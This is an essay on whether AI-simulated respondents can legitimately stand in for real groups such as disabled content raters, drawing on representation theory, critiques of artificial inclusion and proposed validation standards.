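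Researchers can also use a small human sample to correct a large synthetic one. Suppose a model has predicted answers for all 10,000 members of a panel, and 62% of the predictions are "yes". A random 500 of those members then answer the question themselves. The model had predicted that 60% of these 500 would say yes, but only 52% do. The predictions for this group were eight percentage points too high, so the researchers subtract eight points from 62% and report 54%.

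This removes the model's bias on average, but how much the synthetic answers add depends on how well they track individuals. If predictions correlate with real answers at r, the correction can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction r². At the correlation of 0.20 found for digital twins, that is 4%, so 500 human answers plus any number of synthetic ones would be at most about as informative as 521 human answers. The correlation would have to be about 0.7 for the synthetic answers to be worth as much as doubling the human sample.

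Large survey organisations have so far kept to human respondents. Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). NORC takes a similar position in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*.

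## When a simulated perspective may stand for a real group

Most objections to synthetic respondents concern accuracy, but even a perfectly accurate simulation might not be a legitimate substitute for the people it imitates.

Suppose a social network pays 40 disabled people to rate comments about disability, and uses their ratings to decide which comments stay up. It then builds a simulation that predicts their ratings almost perfectly, including how much they disagree. The company ends the raters' contracts and announces that a "representative" model now protects disabled users. No published system is this accurate for a small group, but assuming such accuracy makes the other issues easier to see.

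"Representative" could mean three things here:

- Resemblance: the simulation's ratings match those of disabled people, both on average and in their spread.
- Experience: the simulation conveys what disabled people know from their own lives.
- Authority: the simulation is entitled to speak for disabled people, because they have accepted it and can hold it to account.

The company's simulation resembles the group. But a human rater might have told the company that it was asking the wrong question, because comments calling a wheelchair user "brave" for going shopping never count as toxic and yet wear people down. A model built to reproduce toxicity ratings can't raise that objection. The raters could also have resigned or gone to a journalist if the company had used their ratings to defend a policy they opposed, whereas the company can use the simulation for any new purpose without asking anybody.

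The human panel's authority was also limited, because the company picked the raters and disabled users did not elect them. The raters could still refuse and complain in public, which gave them less authority than an election would have but more than the simulation has.

### Resembling people and acting for them

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated four views of what a representative is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists them as formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive. The formalistic view is about how representatives get their authority and answer for using it. The descriptive view is about whether representatives resemble the people they represent. The symbolic view is about what representatives mean to those people, and the substantive view is about what representatives do for them.

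A simulation can meet the descriptive standard, at least for the kinds of comment it has been tested on. It fails the formalistic standard because the company appoints it and disabled users cannot remove it. Substantive representation requires acting in people's interests and responding to them. The simulation might serve disabled users' interests for a while, but it will respond to a change in their views only if the company collects new ratings.

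Pitkin also discussed the idea that representatives should do whatever the people they represent would have done, which is close to what a simulation offers. This idea is hard to apply when members of a group disagree. If 60% of disabled people would remove a comment and 40% would keep it, even a perfect prediction of both figures does not settle which decision serves them.

*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* draws a related distinction between acting for someone (*vertreten* in German) and portraying something in a certain way (*darstellen*). A portrait of a queen, however accurate, cannot sign a treaty for her. A simulation of disabled raters likewise portrays them, and making it more accurate does not enable it to act for them.

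### When shared identity matters

*Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) argues that whether disadvantaged groups benefit from representatives who share their background depends on what the representatives are doing. If an assembly is only voting between conflicting interests, a right-handed politician can serve left-handers well, provided the politician would lose the next election by ignoring them. If the assembly is discussing the design of surgical instruments, left-handers may know things that the other members don't.

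Mansbridge holds that fair vote-counting requires only that each interest has power in proportion to its numbers, by whatever mechanism. This offers some support for simulated panels, because jury learning counts predicted votes and leaves out discussion. But her example assumes that someone is penalized for getting a group's interests wrong. A model can't lose an election, so the penalty would have to fall on the company, for instance if disabled users could audit the simulation and force the company to bring back the panel.

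Mansbridge's argument about discussion is harder to apply to a model. One of its two conditions is that an issue is so new that nobody has taken a position on it. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black US senator, noticed that an amendment would renew the patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag, and she persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes to defeat it. Mansbridge thinks the amendment would otherwise have passed unnoticed.

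A good simulation might have predicted what Black voters thought of the patent, but only if someone had thought to ask. Moseley-Braun's contribution was to notice that the patent raised a question. A developer could have a model search every new rule for possible objections. It would probably find some, but it would have to rely on objections that people had already written down, and there are fewest of those when an issue is new.

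The other condition is distrust between groups. In the early 1970s Senator Birch Bayh, a supporter of the Equal Rights Amendment, suggested wording modelled on the Fourteenth Amendment. The women campaigning for the ERA distrusted him, partly because one of his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical", and they rejected his wording. Mansbridge believes that a woman senator might have persuaded them, and that the ERA would then very probably have passed. Shared experience helps because it makes people more willing to speak frankly and to believe what they hear. Disabled users who distrust a company have little reason to trust the company's model of them.

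Mansbridge gives two further reasons for shared identity. Seeing members of a group in power counters the belief that they are unfit to rule and makes the institution more legitimate in the group's eyes. Both effects depend on real people visibly holding power, so replacing disabled raters with software works against both.

In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge again says that the effort to have groups represented by their own members should vary with need, and she does not want every group to have its own representatives everywhere. She also warns against essentialising groups. This counts against a panel where one disabled person is supposed to speak for all disabled people, and against a simulation that ignores differences within the group.

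### Knowledge from social position

In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young explains why social position matters even when people who share it disagree. She distinguishes a social group from an aggregate, a set of people whom an outsider has sorted by some attribute, as an insurer sorts smokers. Members of a social group stand in particular relations to each other and to everyone else. Disabled people may vote differently from one another and want different policies, yet many have dealt with the same inaccessible buildings and suspicious officials.

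Young argues that people in different positions learn different things about how a society works. She adds that those with the most power tend to define problems from their own partial view, which can be corrected when others describe their experience. She concludes that including marginalised groups makes decisions better informed as well as fairer. *Representation and Social Perspective* (2000), the next chapter of the same book, argues that including these groups generally requires special measures to bring their members into decision-making bodies.

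Only part of this applies to a model. A simulation built from demographic profiles predicts how a group would answer in aggregate. A language model can also repeat what disabled people have written about their experiences, which can inform a developer who has never read those accounts. But it adds no new experience, and much of what it has learned about disabled people came from people who aren't disabled.

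Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s. It makes the stronger claim that people in subordinate positions can come to understand parts of society that those above them miss, because they have to cope with rules that others made and seldom notice. In most versions of the theory, people have to develop this understanding by comparing their experiences and working out what explains them.

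A model does not occupy such a position, since no shop has ever refused it entry. It may combine thousands of written accounts that no single person has read, which is valuable, but it is passing on other people's testimony. The theory also implies that the company was wasting much of what its human panel could offer. Forty disabled people meeting to discuss the rules would probably have taught the company more than forty people each giving scores on their own.

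The theory can also become essentialist. Mansbridge notes that Black feminist writers who objected to White women speaking for all women sometimes described Black women as sharing a single standpoint.

### Speaking for others

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. One of Alcoff's examples is Anne Cameron, a White Canadian author who wrote in the first person as Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were disempowering Native authors, and she agreed.

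The writers' complaint would still have applied even if Cameron's books had been accurate. It depends on two premises, that attention is limited, so one voice can crowd out another, and that it matters who is speaking as well as what they say. Both apply to a model told "You are a disabled woman", which can produce any number of such voices for almost nothing. But while Cameron could hear the request and act on it herself, disabled people who want a simulation to move over have to persuade the company that runs it.

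Alcoff does not conclude that people should speak only for themselves, which would leave some groups without an advocate. A spokesperson also does not need to be formally elected. Townsend and Lupin describe people who gain the authority to speak for a group just by taking on the role and meeting no objection. They also describe people whom others treat as spokespersons even though neither the person nor the group accepts it, sometimes even after the person protests. The company's simulation is in much the same position as this second kind of spokesperson. Disabled users may not know what the simulation is doing in their name, so their silence would not amount to acceptance.

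### The case against replacement

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 papers and reports and three commercial products that tested or promoted language models as substitutes for human participants. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned speed, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data and six mentioned protecting people from harm. One put the cost of using a model at about a thirtieth of the cost of hiring people online.

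Some of the objections Agnew and colleagues raise are practical. Models invent facts, miss changes in opinion after their training and represent minorities poorly. The team accepts that better technology might solve these problems, but argues that replacing people with models conflicts with three values however good the model is.

Representation means responding to people's interests, and inclusion means sharing power with them. People who take part in a project can withhold their data, opt out, express discontent or resist. Replacing them with a model gives several of these powers to the developer and removes others, since a model will not report an unethical project to a regulator or a newspaper. Some models refused when Sun and colleagues asked them to rate texts as Black people would, but those refusals came from the models' training and are not evidence of whether Black people object.

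Consent also matters here. Agnew and colleagues accept that some communities may want to give up their role in a project, but they object that developers turn to technology without asking those communities.

The third value is understanding. Researchers interpret an answer partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Agnew's team imagines an alien that wanders into a laboratory at night and bumps a computer mouse, recording a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher cannot tell whether the alien preferred anything. This is a good reason not to treat a model's answers as evidence about people without further checks. It is a weaker objection to a simulation that has already matched thousands of real ratings, because people can rely on a measuring instrument such as a thermometer without imagining themselves in its place.

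The argument from inclusion is stronger, but its strength depends on how much power the participants had. Agnew and colleagues also criticise projects that involve people without giving them any influence. A crowdworker who rates 50 comments can quit but will rarely change a policy, so replacing that worker removes less influence than replacing a panel that helps write the rules.

The team also calls these conflicts intrinsic, but describes how developers might ease them. Participants would help set the project's aims, monitor the simulations that stand in for them, and be able to complain and seek redress. The team's real objection is therefore to simulations that the people concerned do not control. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) goes further and argues that models can complement human participants but not replace them.

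### Replies from current practice

A defender of simulation can answer that citing a paid panel of disabled raters makes current practice look better than it is. Often none of the people who rate a comment belongs to the group it is about. A forum that adds a simulated deaf perspective where it had none displaces nobody. This is a good defence of such a forum, but not of a company that dismisses its panel. Once it has the simulation, though, the forum may see no need to recruit deaf people. Mansbridge describes a similar effect in human politics, where voters who share a politician's background can become complacent about whether their interests are protected.

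Another reply is that rating abusive content can be distressing, especially for the people it targets. Agnew and colleagues concede that the technical faults of current models do not refute this argument. But disabled adults can decide for themselves whether to read abuse, given warnings, breaks and decent pay, and a company that decides they need protection excludes them again.

Small groups also get asked for ratings too often. If a forum gets half of its ratings from a group that is 2% of its users, each member has to rate 49 times as many comments as a user outside the group. A simulation could handle routine comments and leave members' time for the ones that matter. Members might welcome that, and the forum can ask them whether they do.

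Finally, a simulation can reveal dissent that a majority label hides, such as deaf people's objections to a joke about deafness. But if the forum has deaf raters' answers, it can publish those instead, and if it has few or none, it has little to check the simulation against.

### Standards of evidence

How much weight these replies carry depends on what the simulation is for, and two proposals from 2026 set conditions by type of use. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, want developers to name the relevant subgroups before testing and to report the worst result alongside the average. Several of these researchers work for Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulated audiences, and the company paid for the other researchers' time. They disclose this and, in their checklist, ask others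 to make the same kind of disclosure.

| Use | What developers must show for each relevant subgroup |
|---|---|
| Exploring ideas or checking the wording of questions | Averages, spread and reactions to wording fall within the range found among people |
| Standing in for a human sample in a comparison | All of the above, plus human-like links between answers, realistic effects in known experiments, and some human answers for correction |
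| Predicting behaviour or dividing resources between groups | Predictions of what people actually do are at least as accurate as simple baselines |

Kutzner and colleagues pay much less attention to consent. They require it when a developer builds a persona from an identifiable person's data, but not when a developer simulates a group. They also turn "procedural justice", which normally concerns who takes part in a decision, into a requirement to document the model, the prompts and the human data. A company could complete the checklist without consulting any disabled people. They acknowledge that their measures do not prove a use is fair.

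The other proposal concerns political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab said a party should ask what the focus group is for, how risky the decision is, and how closely the simulated voters correspond to real ones. Novelli rules out using simulated groups to learn how people make sense of politics, because they miss the silences, the embarrassment and the way people form views as they talk.

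### Finding disputed comments

The least demanding use of a simulated perspective is to pick out comments that people are likely to disagree about and send them to a human panel. The simulation doesn't have to stand for a real group, because people still judge those comments. Its mistakes matter mainly when it misses a comment that the panel should have seen.

Suppose disabled raters would find 1,000 of 10,000 comments abusive. The simulation sends 1,500 comments to the panel, including 900 of the abusive ones. The panel reads 85% fewer comments but still sees 90% of the abuse, which rises from 10% to 60% of what it reads. Screening therefore saves the raters time without sparing them much distress, unless the company also removes the most obvious abuse automatically.

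The company can estimate how much abuse the simulation misses by giving the panel a random sample of the other 8,500 comments. About six in every 500 would be abusive. It should break the result down by type of disability, as Kutzner and colleagues recommend for subgroups, because most of the missed comments might be about deaf people. The company could provide the redress that Agnew's team asks for simply by letting users send comments to the panel.

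### Piloting a rule

A company can also ask simulated users to criticise a draft rule before real people see it. Novelli treats internal brainstorming as close to risk-free, but Kutzner and colleagues require human comparison data even for exploratory use, and want developers to disclose any subgroup for which they have none. These requirements seem excessive for a list of possible objections, which staff can judge for themselves. They make more sense if the company plans to treat a lack of objections as evidence that the rule is fine.

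A pilot study with simulated people can miss problems if they answer more consistently or competently than real people would. Human answers depend on context, including the order of the questions. Kutzner's team cites a survey in which people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it. The two ratings correlated at about 0.32 when the questions were asked in one order and 0.67 in the other. Simulated people whose answers stayed the same in both orders would not reveal that problem with the questionnaire. Models trained to be helpful are also poor at imitating people who don't understand something, so they may easily complete a complaints form that many real users can't.

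### Filling gaps in a human panel

Suppose the company keeps 36 of its disabled raters, simulates four deafblind raters it could not recruit, and counts the simulated votes with the real ones. If the real raters split 19 to 17 in favour of keeping a comment and all four simulated raters vote to remove it, the comment is removed by 21 votes to 19. The company should report the result with and without the simulated votes, and ask more people whenever the two results differ.

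Kutzner and colleagues require some human answers to correct the simulated ones in this kind of use. They cite a study in which uncorrected simulations left a bias of 24% to 86% in population estimates, while correction with a small human sample brought it below 5%. But they point out that 30 people from a subgroup are too few to support a strong claim about whether a simulation of it is accurate. The company in this example has no deafblind raters, so it could ask a deafblind organisation whether it would prefer a simulated vote, an empty seat or help with recruitment.

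Jury learning can keep predicting a person's judgements long after they have stopped rating. Someone who agreed to rate 20 comments has not obviously agreed to have their predicted votes counted on millions of others for years. Kutzner's team would require a person's consent for a persona built from their data, and Novelli considers copies of real individuals the most accurate simulations but also the most legally problematic. Meaningful consent would let raters see what their copy is used for, set an end date for it and withdraw it.

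### Deciding outcomes

A simulation is hardest to justify when it alone decides the matter. Novelli would not let a party use simulated voters to decide whether to join an alliance, because so much depends on the result. Kutzner and colleagues would want evidence about behaviour, which on a social network might mean whether disabled users report a comment, block its author or leave. If the simulation fails for deaf users, good results for disabled users as a whole do not make up for it. Mansbridge would keep even assemblies of randomly chosen citizens advisory for a good while, and a simulated assembly has a weaker claim to binding power.

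A large network cannot have a human panel review every comment, though, and the classifier that a simulation would replace already decides without one. Hiding a comment until someone appeals is much easier to justify than permanently banning its author. To meet the conditions Agnew's team sets, appeals would have to go to people, including disabled people, who can overrule the simulation and have it switched off.

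The company should also be careful how it describes the verdict. It can say "our model predicts that most disabled raters would object", which outsiders can test, but it would be false to say "disabled users have decided". Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about leaders asking AI what the public thinks and then reflecting the answer back to the public. The same could happen on a social network. If users keep reading that disabled people find a certain joke harmless, some will come to believe it, and their ratings may then train the next model.
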